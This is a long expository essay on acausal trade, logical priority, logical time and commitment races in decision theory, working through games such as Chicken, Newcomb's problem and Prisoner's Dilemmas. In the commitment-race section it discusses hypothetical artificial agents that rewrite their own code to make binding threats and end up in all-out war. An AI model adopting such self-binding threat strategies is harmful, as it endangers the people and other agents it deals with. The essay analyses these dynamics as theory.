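How much there is to gain depends on how likely each player thinks it is that others share its values. Treutlein works through cases with two equally common types and a very large number of players, using two assumptions about diminishing returns. His formulas give these gains over acting alone:

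| Probability that another player shares one's own values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns (a billion units of resources) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

If all the agents wanted the same thing, they would have nothing to trade. Treutlein also warns that assuming a common prior is unrealistic, at least for humans. Civilisations that have never met could easily start from different probabilities, and he says this might reduce the gains further or break the analysis.

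### The dead and the unborn

LessWrong's description of acausal trade includes cases where one agent lives in the other's future. If Bob lives in Alice's future and she can leave things for him to find, they are not causally isolated, but he cannot affect her or repay her. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people who think alike, each of whom can keep $2 or give $5 to the next. As long as nobody knows their place in the line, each has reason to give, since their own giving suggests that the person before them gave too.

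This arrangement fails if everyone knows the order. The first person has nobody before her, so she keeps her $2. The second predicts this, expects nothing from her whatever he does, and keeps his $2 as well. The third predicts what the second will do, and the same reasoning continues down the line. Almost everyone ends up with $2 instead of $5 because they all know who is first. Oesterheld suggests that people well down the line might do better not to think about the start of it. But one person who does think about it can stop giving and set off the same reasoning in everyone behind. Updateless participants would keep giving even if they knew their places.

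Between permanently isolated civilisations, "already dead" and "not yet born" have no definite meaning, because relativity gives their histories no common order. Alice therefore needs to ask whether somebody in Bob's civilisation makes a similar choice at some point in its history, and whether she can still do anything for that agent's goals, rather than whether the civilisation still exists. If Bob cares only about his own comfort, she can't help him whether he is alive or dead, because nothing she does can affect him. Only agents who care about the world beyond themselves can therefore take part in a bargain.

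Some people doubt that anyone could care about agents they cannot affect. One reply on LessWrong is that people already do something similar when they are upset by the suffering of people who died long ago. This shows that such concern is possible, though perhaps not that it is common or strong enough to support much trade.

It is also unclear whether a bargain should include agents who can give little or nothing back. Oesterheld thinks it should, because if we look for ways to exclude others, agents elsewhere will probably look for ways to exclude us. Treutlein describes three players, two of whom can help each other a lot, while the third can do little for either. Under the Nash solution, the two get 4.33 each and the third gets 5.67. The two could get 5 each by leaving the third out, so they have a clear reason to do so unless they take seriously Oesterheld's worry that they would be excluded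 themselves.

### Is it a bargain at all?

A causal theorist can object that this is not a bargain, because nobody makes or accepts an offer and nobody could enforce an agreement. Alice spends resources on concert halls, and Bob does what he would have done anyway. At best, her generosity is a sign of his, and producing the sign does not make him generous, just as moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather.

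Many philosophers share the intuition behind this objection. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal reasoners take both, because the prediction has already been made. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing, but he reports a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

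The usual examples for this objection are medical. Suppose a gene makes people want to chew gum and also gives them deadly throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects a little against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Everybody should therefore chew, but an evidential reasoner seems to have a reason not to, because chewing is a sign of having the gene.

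Oesterheld has two replies. The first is that the gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, whereas two near-copies make the same choice because they reason the same way. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, takes account of the second kind of link and ignores the first. This reply helps functional reasoners more than evidential ones. The second reply is that even an evidential reasoner can justify chewing. The gene works through a craving, and someone who decides by thinking about the study already knows why she is deciding as she is, so her decision gives her little further evidence about her genes. That is persuasive if she knows what moves her, but people are often wrong about their own motives.

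A different objection is that Alice could back out at the last moment, after Bob has committed to cooperating. A reply on LessWrong is that a partner good enough to trade with would have predicted this too. The objection is also hard to state for isolated agents, because there may be no fact about whether Alice's last moment comes after Bob's commitment, and she couldn't find out that he had committed.

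Causal theorists accept some cooperation between copies. If a causal reasoner learned that somebody would copy her tonight and make her play the letter game against her copies tomorrow, she would try to commit to cooperating before the copying, perhaps by self-hypnosis, because this would cause all the copies to cooperate. A commitment made after the copying would affect only her. Oesterheld concedes that this reasoning doesn't extend to distant civilisations, because nobody will copy them from a future version of us.

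Treutlein accepts part of the objection. He says this kind of cooperation involves no actual bargaining, only agents choosing based on their beliefs about one another. He uses bargaining theory because the agents must still settle on a compromise, and distant agents might also think of a solution that follows from plausible principles. So the causal theorist may be right that Alice isn't bargaining, but must still show that she has no reason to cooperate.

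Someone unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right might still cooperate. In the letter game, a causal reasoner counts cooperating as a loss of $5, while an evidential reasoner who expects everybody to match her counts it as a gain of $33. If a dollar matters equally under both theories, cooperating is worth it for anyone who gives evidential decision theory a probability above 5/38, or about 13%. With 2,000 other participants instead of 19, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Treutlein mentions a wager of this kind, which could favour cooperation for anyone with any confidence in the evidential view. The wager requires some correlation between the participants' choices, since adding participants only multiplies the effect of that correlation.

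All the calculations in favour of cooperating assume that correlation, but Treutlein doubts that agents can take it as given. Alice has to estimate what Bob would do if she cooperated, and what Bob would do depends on his estimate of what she would do if he cooperated. Neither can finish forming beliefs before choosing, because each one's beliefs are partly about how the other would choose.

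## Can one agent come first in reasoning rather than in time?

This circle breaks if one agent can predict the other without being predicted in return. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, and Alice has a complete and accurate model of how Bob decides. She runs it, finds that he goes straight, and swerves. Bob has no such model of her, but he knows that she will predict him and respond, so he only has to pick the action that works out best for him once she responds. He goes straight and gets 4, and she gets 2, as if she had watched him bolt his steering wheel in place.

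Bob has logical priority because Alice takes his choice as given, while he can treat hers as depending on his. This priority doesn't depend on when Alice runs her model. She could run it a billion years before Bob was born or after he died, or in a galaxy so distant that "before" and "after" have no definite meaning.

Correlation alone wouldn't put either agent first. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, also uses two distant calculators doing the same sum. Both displays depend on the arithmetic, but neither depends on the other. A third machine that worked out what one calculator would display and then added 1 would be logically later than that calculator, wherever and whenever it ran.

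### Who acts first?

The question of logical order came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Wei Dai had thought of a game in which following timeless decision theory seemed to be a mistake. A powerful being called Omega builds two AIs that follow the theory, and you submit a third AI. Two of the three, picked at random, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Omega's AIs can read the program you submitted, but they don't know which opponent they face.

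Suppose you submit a causal reasoner, which always defects. If one of Omega's AIs cooperates, it has an even chance of meeting its twin, which will also cooperate, and an even chance of meeting your AI. Its expected payoff is 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5. If it defects, it gets 1 against either opponent. So it cooperates, and your AI gets 6 when it plays. If you had submitted a third follower of timeless decision theory, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got only 5. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners".

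Yudkowsky replied that Omega's AIs might instead adopt a policy of defecting whenever somebody submits a causal reasoner, to discourage people from submitting one. But you could submit one anyway, to discourage the AIs from adopting that policy. Which side gives way depends on which one takes the other's policy as given. Yudkowsky listed "who acts first" among the open problems for his theory.

He also compared the causal reasoner to a piece of cardboard with "D" for "defect" written on it. If nobody chose what to write, the cardboard goes logically first, because it responds to nothing. But if you write "D" because you expect the others to cooperate regardless, you are responding to a prediction about them, so it is much less clear that you went first.

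A reply apparently by Dai suggested that logical order depends on which agent can simulate the other. Suppose A has trustworthy information about B's program and either enough computing power to run it or enough intelligence to find a shortcut, while B cannot do the same to A. Then B comes first and A second, because A has to take B's decision as given. This is the order in the game of Chicken above.

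Yudkowsky objected that moving second was a disadvantage in every example he knew, and that rational agents should never regret having more computing power, because they can always use less of it. He argued that if both players want to be logically first, probably neither will be, and no fixed order will bind them both.

Another participant doubted that using less power is so easy. If Alice decides not to think about Bob, an opponent who reasons like her may decide not to think about her. Bob may also doubt that she has stopped thinking about him, since he can't simulate her to check. A player who lacks the power, and whose opponent knows this, doesn't have these problems. This seems right, so the weaker player in Chicken can get the advantage of being first without being clever.

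### When being predicted hurts

Yudkowsky had asked for games in which moving second is better, and other participants soon suggested some. A general who knows the enemy's plan has an advantage, although reaching a hill earlier in time is also an advantage. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair price may each want the other to name a price first. In rock-paper-scissors, Alice wins every time if she can simulate Bob.

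The thread also describes a case in which prediction hurts both players. Two similar agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one has enough computing power to simulate the other completely. She is in the same position as someone who has seen his choice, so she defects. He expects this and defects too. A reader asked how the weaker player could expect this without being able to simulate the stronger one. The weaker player doesn't need a full simulation if he can work out that anyone in her position would defect.

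These are the payoffs when neither player can predict the other and when only Alice can predict Bob. Her payoff comes first, and a win at rock-paper-scissors counts as 1 and a loss as −1:

| | Neither predicts | Alice predicts Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken, mixed equilibrium | 8/3, 8/3 | 2, 4 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, near-copies | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Bob does well in Chicken because Alice's best response to his going straight is to swerve, which is what he wants. In rock-paper-scissors, her best response to any move is to beat it, so he loses whatever he plays if she predicts it. Even in Chicken, logical priority helps Bob only if he uses it. If he swerves out of caution and Alice predicts it, she goes straight and he gets 2, which is less than he could have expected if she had known nothing about him.

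Somebody could object that Alice goes first in rock-paper-scissors, because she can settle on a rule, such as "rock if he plays scissors", before working out what Bob does. In one reply in the thread, Bob divides the number formed by the first googolplex digits of pi by 3 and uses the remainder to pick his move. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, so no real computer could do this, but suppose that Bob can and Alice can't. Alice then can't apply her rule, because she can't work out his move. The rule is useful to her only if she can simulate him, which supports the suggestion that simulation settles the order.

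The thread proposes a tournament between programs with exactly equal computing power. Each program can read the other's code, has no source of random numbers, and gets exactly 100 million steps. A program that stops without choosing a move loses 2 points. One solution uses SHA-512, a standard function that scrambles its input into 512 unpredictable-looking bits. The programmer picks a random starting value, and the program scrambles it repeatedly until time has almost run out, then uses the result to pick rock, paper or scissors. As far as anyone knows, the only way to get the result is to do all the scrambling. If Alice's program repeats the whole calculation, it runs out of time before it can use the answer. Neither program can therefore come after the other in reasoning by working out its opponent's move before choosing its own, even though each has the other's complete code.

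Real agents also have to decide whether a prediction is worth the effort. Halpern and Pass, in *Algorithmic Rationality*, count the computation a strategy requires against a player's payoff, and find that a game may then have no Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose that randomising takes slightly more effort than playing a fixed move. Whatever Bob does, some fixed move gives Alice at least as good a result as randomising, for less effort, so she never randomises. By the same reasoning, neither does Bob. But no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, because at least one player could switch and win. So if thinking takes effort, there may be no stable answer even to who predicts whom.

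### Agent simulates predictor

More computing power can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem, where the closed box holds $1 million only if the predictor expects you to leave the open one. Suppose the predictor is a fairly simple program that reasons about your choice without simulating every step, and you have enough computing power to run it yourself. You run it, find out what is in the closed box, conclude that your choice can't change it, and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without your computing power, since anyone who reasons this way will take both. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and you get only the $1,000 in the open one.

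An evidential or functional decision theorist who lacked the power to run the program would take only the closed box and get $1 million. The weaker reasoner gains by being easy to predict and by not knowing what the predictor has done. Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor".

The obvious remedy is to avoid running the program or to ignore its result, as an updateless agent would. But a decision theory also has to specify how much thinking an agent does before choosing. In the 2009 version of Dai's updateless theory, a separate module handled mathematical reasoning, and the agent could not choose how it worked. If the module completed the simulation, the agent could not ignore the result. In the thread, Dai lists this as another unsolved problem.

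The example also challenges the idea that simulation determines which agent comes first. The predictor seems to come first because you can run it, but you seem to as well, since it has correctly predicted you by a shortcut.

### Logical time

Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) proposes a broader way to describe these orders. In logical time, a choice is later than a piece of reasoning if the choice depends on the result of that reasoning. Suppose a chess player thinks about moving her bishop, plays out the rest of the game in her head, loses, and so leaves the bishop where it is. Her actual move is logically later than the imagined game, even though that game never took place.

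Logical truth is timeless in the sense that 123 times 456 was 56,088 long before anybody multiplied them. Demski accepts this but points out that any system of logic has to prove some things before others. His first toy model is a machine that proves every theorem in turn, for instance in order of proof length. A theorem's logical time is when the machine proves it. If "Bob goes straight" takes 1,000 steps to prove, and "Alice swerves" takes those same 1,000 steps plus another 400, Bob's choice comes first in logical time.

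This model orders any two choices that the machine can prove, even unrelated ones. If "Carol swerves" takes 999 steps to prove, Carol comes before Bob even if neither has ever thought about the other. Proof length also depends on the machine's starting axioms. A different set could shorten Alice's proof and lengthen Carol's, much as a change of reference frame can reverse the order of two distant events. The order is meaningful when one choice appears in the reasoning behind the other, but a difference in proof length doesn't show that it does.

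Demski then lets agents use different logics. A stronger logic has extra axioms, which can make some proofs much shorter. Suppose a predictor uses a strong logic to find a short proof of what an agent will do, while the agent has a weaker logic but can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that gives it access to proofs of any length. Logical time now has two dimensions, proof length and logical strength. The agent is later in proof length and the predictor is later in logical strength, so each can be in a position to predict the other.

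The agent can't see this loop. In its own weaker logic, the predictor's output has a short proof and seems already settled, so the agent concludes that it can't influence the output. An observer using the stronger logic can see that the agent would do better by acting as if it controlled the predictor. The powerful agent made the same mistake in Newcomb's problem.

Demski thinks that the two dimensions reduce to one under logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. Given enough time, a reasoner who uses this method learns to predict what stronger logics would predict, so extra logical strength has much the same effect as extra computing time. A quick reasoner can still predict a slower and more thorough one well by looking at what similar agents have done in similar situations, but any prediction made without running the whole calculation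 may be wrong. The thorough agent's decision always adds a little information to even a good prediction, so Demski argues that the decision comes later than the prediction and there is no loop.

The same is true of stronger logics, in his view, because adding axioms can introduce a contradiction. So loops in logical time seem to depend on idealised predictors that cannot make mistakes. This helps determine what comes after what, but not what the agent should do. If a prediction is right 99.9% of the time, an agent who ignores the connection will still usually find the box empty.

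### Practice games that nobody played

The title of Demski's post comes from the idea that agents can learn from smaller versions of the problem they face. One such version is the same game with less time for both players to think. An agent who has worked through these versions can treat a one-time game as the latest in a long series. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it could play tit-for-tat, cooperating if the other player cooperated when both had slightly less time to think.

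In Chicken, Alice could have a policy of going straight in the smaller games to teach Bob to swerve in the larger ones. If Bob learns this, she has logical priority, but if he has the same policy, they crash at every size. Demski takes this difficulty from work by Yoav Shoham and colleagues on agents that learn while playing one another. Each agent wants to learn the best response to the other and also to teach the other something useful through its behavior, and it is hard to say how an agent should combine the two.

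Repetition can't be expected to settle which agent comes first. The folk theorem, a well-known result in game theory, shows that almost any outcome is possible in a game that players repeat indefinitely, including one in which they nearly always defect. So even if Alice and Bob are isolated agents who both think in terms of logical time and imagine the same practice games, either may teach the other to swerve.

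### Spacelike separation without space

Demski notes that the idea of logical time had already appeared in Scott Garrabrant's post *Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You*. Garrabrant pictures the world as a network in which arrows run from each thing to whatever depends on it. If a path of arrows leads from you to something, that thing is in your future and you control it. If a path leads from something to you, that thing is in your past and you observe it. Everything else is spacelike separated from you. Someone calculating the whole network could work out the spacelike separated things before or after your decision and get the same answers.

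These arrows don't have to match the light cones of physics. If somebody dug a canal in the next valley yesterday, and it has made no difference to what Bob sees or thinks, Garrabrant would count the digging as spacelike separated from him. Bob's choice is in Alice's logical past if she works it out and responds to it, even if no signal can ever pass between them. If neither models the other, their choices are spacelike separated in the network as well, and neither comes first in any sense that could matter to their decisions.

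The post's title refers to the usual justification for Bayesian probability, the standard method for revising degrees of belief in light of evidence. That justification assumes that believing something doesn't affect whether it is true. Garrabrant's counterexample is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence", which is true if you give it a probability of 0.3 and false if you give it 0.7.

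Alice may face a similar problem. If Bob predicts how likely she thinks he is to go straight, and chooses accordingly, her probability helps determine his choice. She can't settle on that probability first and then decide what to do. Garrabrant's distinction explains how an agent can form ordinary beliefs about another agent that isn't thinking about it, but works less well when the other agent is predicting those beliefs.

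One reader objected that we often don't know things in our past, such as how a covered coin landed. Garrabrant conceded that he couldn't cleanly separate the known past from the unknown past. If you watch several tosses of a biased coin, for example, the bias must come before the tosses in the network, but you still don't know exactly what it is. Similarly, Alice presumably might know something about the kind of mind Bob has without knowing enough to say what he will do.

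### When each depends on the other

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* lists four ways two decisions, A and B, can be related: neither depends on the other, A depends on B, B depends on A, or each depends on the other. One agent comes first only when exactly one of the decisions depends on the other.

Two agents' choices can depend on each other without either coming first, but not if the agents simulate each other step by step. Alice would simulate Bob simulating Alice simulating Bob, and neither would ever finish. Some programs avoid this regress by looking for proofs instead. One called FairBot cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots can read each other's code, both find the proof and cooperate. This proof exists because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that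 a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate.

RaifBot reverses this by defecting if it can prove the other program will defect, and cooperating otherwise. By the same argument, two RaifBots both defect. Both outcomes are self-fulfilling, so which one occurs depends on what the programs try to prove.

Other loops have no consistent solution of this kind. *In Strategic Time* calls one such program ContrarianBot. Adapted to Chicken, it goes straight if it can prove that the other driver will swerve, and otherwise swerves. Suppose it plays against a copy of itself. If either program could prove that the other would swerve, both could, and both would go straight, which would make the proofs wrong. As long as the logic proves only true statements, then, neither can prove that the other will swerve, so both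 swerve and get 3.

Against a program that always goes straight, ContrarianBot can't prove that its opponent will swerve, so it swerves and gets 2 while its opponent gets 4. The rigid program has logical priority because it ignores its opponent, like Yudkowsky's piece of cardboard, though two rigid programs would crash. A rigid program doesn't need to have less computing power than its opponent, because one that could simulate everything its opponent did but went straight regardless would get the same result. One-way simulation therefore gives a clear order only if the simulator uses what it learns.

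There is some disagreement about whether ordinary game theory already contains loops. Demski argues that a Nash equilibrium in effect lets each player be logically later than the other, since each strategy is a best response to the other. *In Strategic Time* distinguishes a choice you wouldn't want to change if you learned the other player's from a choice you make because you already know theirs. The distinction seems right for hidden Chicken, where neither driver has to know what the other will do. But each player in an equilibrium still needs the right expectations about the other's strategy, and Demski can fairly ask where those expectations come from.

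### Whose logical time?

Demski calls logical time an informal concept and asks readers not to take it too seriously. He says he is interested in defining it formally only through formal work on logical causality, the question of what would follow if a calculation came out differently. He thinks logical time adds nothing formal to that question. So two agents who disagree about which calculations depend on which can't use logical time to settle the disagreement.

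A commenter called dranorter raises this possibility using a story from *Timeless Decision Theory*. A selfish traveller is dying in the desert, and Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is very good at reading faces, offers to drive him to town for $100, payable on arrival. The traveller promises to pay, but he would have no selfish reason to do so once in town. Ekman sees that he is lying and drives off.

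Dranorter imagines the traveller asking for a second chance. Promising again won't help, because he is still the person who lied a moment ago. He needs to show that he has learned from his failure, and so is logically later than it, and that he won't reason his way back to selfishness during the drive. This might be easy if he and Ekman had the same idea of logical time, since they could agree on some sign that he had learned. But dranorter points out that agents may have no incentive to imagine the same series of practice games, or may be unable to.

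In Chicken, the players have an incentive to disagree about whose choice comes first. Alice can imagine a series of games in which agents like her taught agents like Bob to swerve, and Bob can imagine the reverse, so each has a logical order in which their own choice comes first. Observers in different reference frames can convert each other's measurements with Lorentz's formula, but Alice and Bob have no formula for converting one series into the other.

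Isolation makes even one-way prediction harder. The 2009 suggestion required trustworthy information about the other agent's program, and a civilisation beyond the horizon can't send its program to the agent trying to predict it. Alice might simulate millions of plausible civilisations and happen to include one that decides exactly as Bob does. How much would this help Bob?

Suppose she predicts him correctly and responds with probability r. Otherwise, she goes straight with probability q, whatever he does. When she predicts him, he gets 4 by going straight and 2 by swerving, a difference of 2. When she doesn't, the difference is 4(1 − q) − (3 − q) = 1 − 3q. On average, he therefore gains

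2r + (1 − r)(1 − 3q)

by going straight instead of swerving. If q is 1/3, as in the mixed equilibrium, this comes to 2r. A one-in-a-million chance that she predicts him is then worth two millionths of a point. If q is 0.4, going straight pays only if r is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Bob can raise r by choosing a policy that somebody who knows little about him could guess. Going straight whatever happens is about as simple as a policy can be, so a distant agent might well think of it. But Alice could adopt it for the same reason.

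## Does committing first help when nobody can see the commitment?

If Alice and Bob both commit to going straight whatever happens, they crash. This is the danger in what Kokotajlo calls commitment races. He describes agents who choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves because they consider only their current options, not how those options came about. When two such agents meet, the one that has already committed gets its way, so each has a reason to commit before thinking carefully about what it is committing to.

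Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem, though in 2020 he added a note calling it one of the most important things to think about.

### A race without a shared clock

Kokotajlo says that "first" and "later" here depend on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline and gives way to the commitments it has learned about by then. If Alice commits in year 10,000 of her civilisation's history and Bob in year 3 million of his, neither is late as long as neither knew about the other's commitment.

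In a commitment race, both agents can be first in Kokotajlo's sense, because each can bind itself before learning anything about the other. This differs from a running race, where the shared track and clock allow only one winner. If both agents commit to driving straight in Chicken, they crash.

Suppose each driver can either commit to going straight or wait, and a driver who waits learns of any commitment the other has made. If both wait, they play hidden Chicken, and each has an expected payoff of 8/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

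| | Bob commits | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice commits | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| Alice waits | 2, 4 | 8/3, 8/3 |

This is another game of Chicken, with "commit" in place of "go straight". In the equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, each commits with probability c, where

4(1 − c) = 2c + (8/3)(1 − c), and so c = 2/5.

Each driver then expects 2.4, less than the 8/3 they could expect if neither could commit. They crash one time in five instead of one time in nine. Being able to commit would help either driver if the other couldn't, but it hurts them both when both can.

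### What an unseen commitment is worth

Isolated agents can't find out about each other's commitments by waiting. If Bob can't predict Alice's commitment either, bolting her steering wheel only stops her from changing her mind. It leaves her exactly as well off as going straight without bolting it, so it's worth doing only if the probability that Bob goes straight is below the usual 1/3.

Now suppose Bob may predict her commitment, and let a be the probability that he swerves if she commits. Her expected payoff from committing is 4a, which is more than the 8/3 she gets in the mixed equilibrium only if a is above 2/3. Bob already swerves two thirds of the time in that equilibrium without knowing anything about her, so committing helps her only if it makes him more likely to swerve than that. If he has committed too, a is zero and both get nothing.

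These numbers are only an illustration, but they help to show what Alice is betting on. Here is what she gets against three kinds of opponent:

| | Alice commits | Alice swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Bob predicts her and responds | 4 | 2 |
| Bob has committed to going straight | 0 | 2 |
| Bob does neither, and goes straight 1/3 of the time | 8/3 | 8/3 |

Committing earns her 2 points more than swerving against an opponent who predicts her, and 2 points fewer against one who has committed. It makes no difference against anyone else. So she should commit only if Bob is more likely to be predicting her than to have committed himself. If each driver lost 97 points in a crash instead of getting nothing, he would have to be about 50 times as likely to be predicting her as to have committed.

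Kokotajlo thinks that bargaining without contact makes the pressure to commit worse, because many other agents are in effect observing your thoughts and acting on what they see. Bluffing is then impossible, and a real commitment is very effective. This argument is good if the others are excellent predictors. But if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that Bob predicts Alice, a two-in-a-million chance that he has committed is enough to make her own commitment a mistake.

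### Two ideas of a fair share

Agents who only want to defend themselves can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and are locked into all-out war.

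For example, suppose Alice and Bob have to divide 12 units of land and get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice could use all 12, but Bob has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 8 and Bob 4, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If Alice follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and Bob follows Nash, she insists on 8 and he insists on 6, but there are only 12 units, and each thinks the other is bullying them. If they swapped principles, she would ask for 6 and he would ask for 4, leaving 2 units over.

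The two solutions are sometimes much closer. In the earlier example where Alice and Bob spend resources on each other's goals, each spends 1.846 units on Bob's goal under the Nash solution and 1.848 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Agents who had committed to punishing any departure from their own standard would still fight over the difference.

Kokotajlo's two agents are isolated only until they meet. If they were permanently isolated, each could fight only by harming things in its own region that the other cared about, and neither would ever find out what the other had done. Punishing the other agent this way would help only if it had predicted the punishment and behaved better as a result. Otherwise, the punishment would do harm without any benefit.

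One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas a program could do it by changing its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. He asks how badly this would have gone if she had been physically able to make any commitment she liked. People also worry about their reputations. Someone who hands over their lunch money expects the bully to come back tomorrow, so even a coward has a reason to refuse. Isolated agents have no future dealings with each other and no onlookers, so only being predicted could give them a similar reason to refuse.

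### Committing to everything at once

An updateless agent doesn't need a separate bolt for every steering wheel. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $500, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gets you nothing, so most agents would keep the money. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

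(1/2 × $500) − (1/2 × $100) = $200.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best at the start, so it pays.

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. A single policy settles every decision the agent might face. This helps against an opponent that adapts to what it learns, because the opponent can predict that the updateless agent won't give way.

Committing first doesn't help against another updateless agent. Suppose Alice starts out believing that there is an 80% chance that Bob will predict her and respond, and a 20% chance that he will go straight regardless. Going straight is worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to her, while swerving is worth only 2 because Bob will go straight in either case, so she goes straight. If Bob starts with the same beliefs about her, he goes straight too, and each gets nothing, even though each followed the best policy given their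 starting beliefs. Which of them yields, if either does, depends on those beliefs, and being updateless doesn't determine what they are.

Alice can learn whatever she likes, but she has to decide in advance which facts she will let change her behavior, and at that point she knows less about which ones will be useful. Suppose she learns that Bob always goes straight. If she decides whether to use this fact by asking what is best for her now, she swerves, and a Bob who foresaw this would have gone straight for that reason. If she ignores the fact because she had always planned to, she is updateless about it and may crash.

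She also has to decide how long to think before committing to a policy, since no real agent can work out every consequence of its beliefs. Another year of game theory might give her a better policy, and it might also lead her to work out what Bob has committed to.

### Thinking of something too late

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an agent should do if it fixes its policy and then thinks of a possibility it had never considered. Their example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees the move before making her own. The predictor predicts her whole policy before it moves, and picks its best response. It goes straight if she would swerve on seeing that, and swerves if she would go straight regardless. So although the predictor moves first in time, it has to adapt to Alice's policy.

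Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 in a crash. Suppose that with probability c the predictor is "crazy" and will go straight whatever her policy is. Always going straight then gives her an expected −10c. Being willing to swerve gives her −1, because the predictor will go straight whether or not it is crazy. So she should be willing to swerve if c is above 1/10. With the payoffs from Alice and Bob's game, always going straight gives her 4(1 − c) and being willing to swerve gives her 2, so the threshold is 1/2.

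Suppose next that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always going straight, sees the predictor go straight, and then realizes that it might be crazy. If she is a closed-minded updateless agent, she sticks to her policy anyway. If she is an open-minded one, she asks what probability she should have given this possibility at the beginning, and switches to the policy that is best given that probability, among those she can still follow. She then swerves if the probability is above 1/10.

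This saves her from a crazy predictor but lets a normal one exploit her. A normal predictor can foresee that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight. She gets −1, even though the same predictor would have swerved for a more stubborn driver. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best according to its improved beliefs. They prefer following the better beliefs, even if the agent is sometimes exploited. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence, and lists a defence of it that Demski published in 2024.

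That preference seems reasonable, but an agent in a commitment race has a reason to resist it. Macé and colleagues note that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The trick in their example wouldn't work on an isolated Alice, because she never sees the other driver's move. But new possibilities can still occur to her while she thinks, and a good enough predictor could plan for that.

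### Is there any hurry?

Perhaps isolated agents have no reason to rush. The pressure to commit early comes from the danger of learning the other side's commitment. Agents in contact could learn this at any moment, but if Alice and Bob are isolated, she learns his commitment only by working it out, and she can put that off. She could spend a million years studying bargaining in general, choose a commitment, and only then start to think about Bob. The only other constraint is that her reasoning must stay simple enough for Bob to predict its conclusion.

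This seems right about clock time, but Alice may not be able to study bargaining in general without learning something about Bob. Always going straight is such an obvious policy that she can infer, without simulating anybody, that he may well have adopted it. She could resolve beforehand to ignore any such inference, but that is itself a commitment, and she would have to make it before she had done much thinking.

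Agents that commit without thinking are a harder problem. Suppose Alice meets a rock with "I always go straight" painted on it. Like Yudkowsky's piece of cardboard, the rock doesn't respond to anything, so she does best to swerve. If Alice should swerve for the rock, why shouldn't Bob make himself just as unresponsive?

One answer is that ordinary rocks have no power and want nothing. If a rock has bargaining power, somebody probably made it that way, and Alice's real opponent is the maker. If she refuses to yield to manufactured rocks, a maker who predicts this gains nothing by making one. Makers could disguise their rocks as natural ones, but if they did this often, others would become suspicious of all rocks.

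Alice might want to make an exception for agents that committed before considering how she would respond. Refusing to yield can't deter an agent that never thought about her refusal, so she just loses the 2 points she would get by swerving. But if she makes this exception, agents can again benefit from committing without thinking. Bob can't exploit this deliberately, because if he commits in order to benefit from her exception, he has considered her response and doesn't qualify. But an agent could still do well by committing hastily, as long as it didn't know that this was a good idea.

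A defender of refusing could say that even a very simple agent may share some basic reasoning with Alice. Her refusal would then be evidence that such agents expect refusal, and therefore that fewer of them make the demand. This is possible, but it relies on a correlation between very different minds, which is even harder to estimate than one between near-copies.

### Softer commitments

Much of the danger comes from commitments that are all or nothing, like a bolted steering wheel. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each demand a share d of some resource, measured in percent, and that together they demand too much. Each destroys whatever the other holds beyond what their own demand leaves over. Each also destroys a further k points of the other's share for every point by which their own share falls short of their demand. If both demand the same amount, each ends up with a share x, where

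x = (100 − d) − k(d − x), and so x = (100 − (1 + k)d)/(1 − k).

With k = 1/2, the results are:

| Each demands | Each ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
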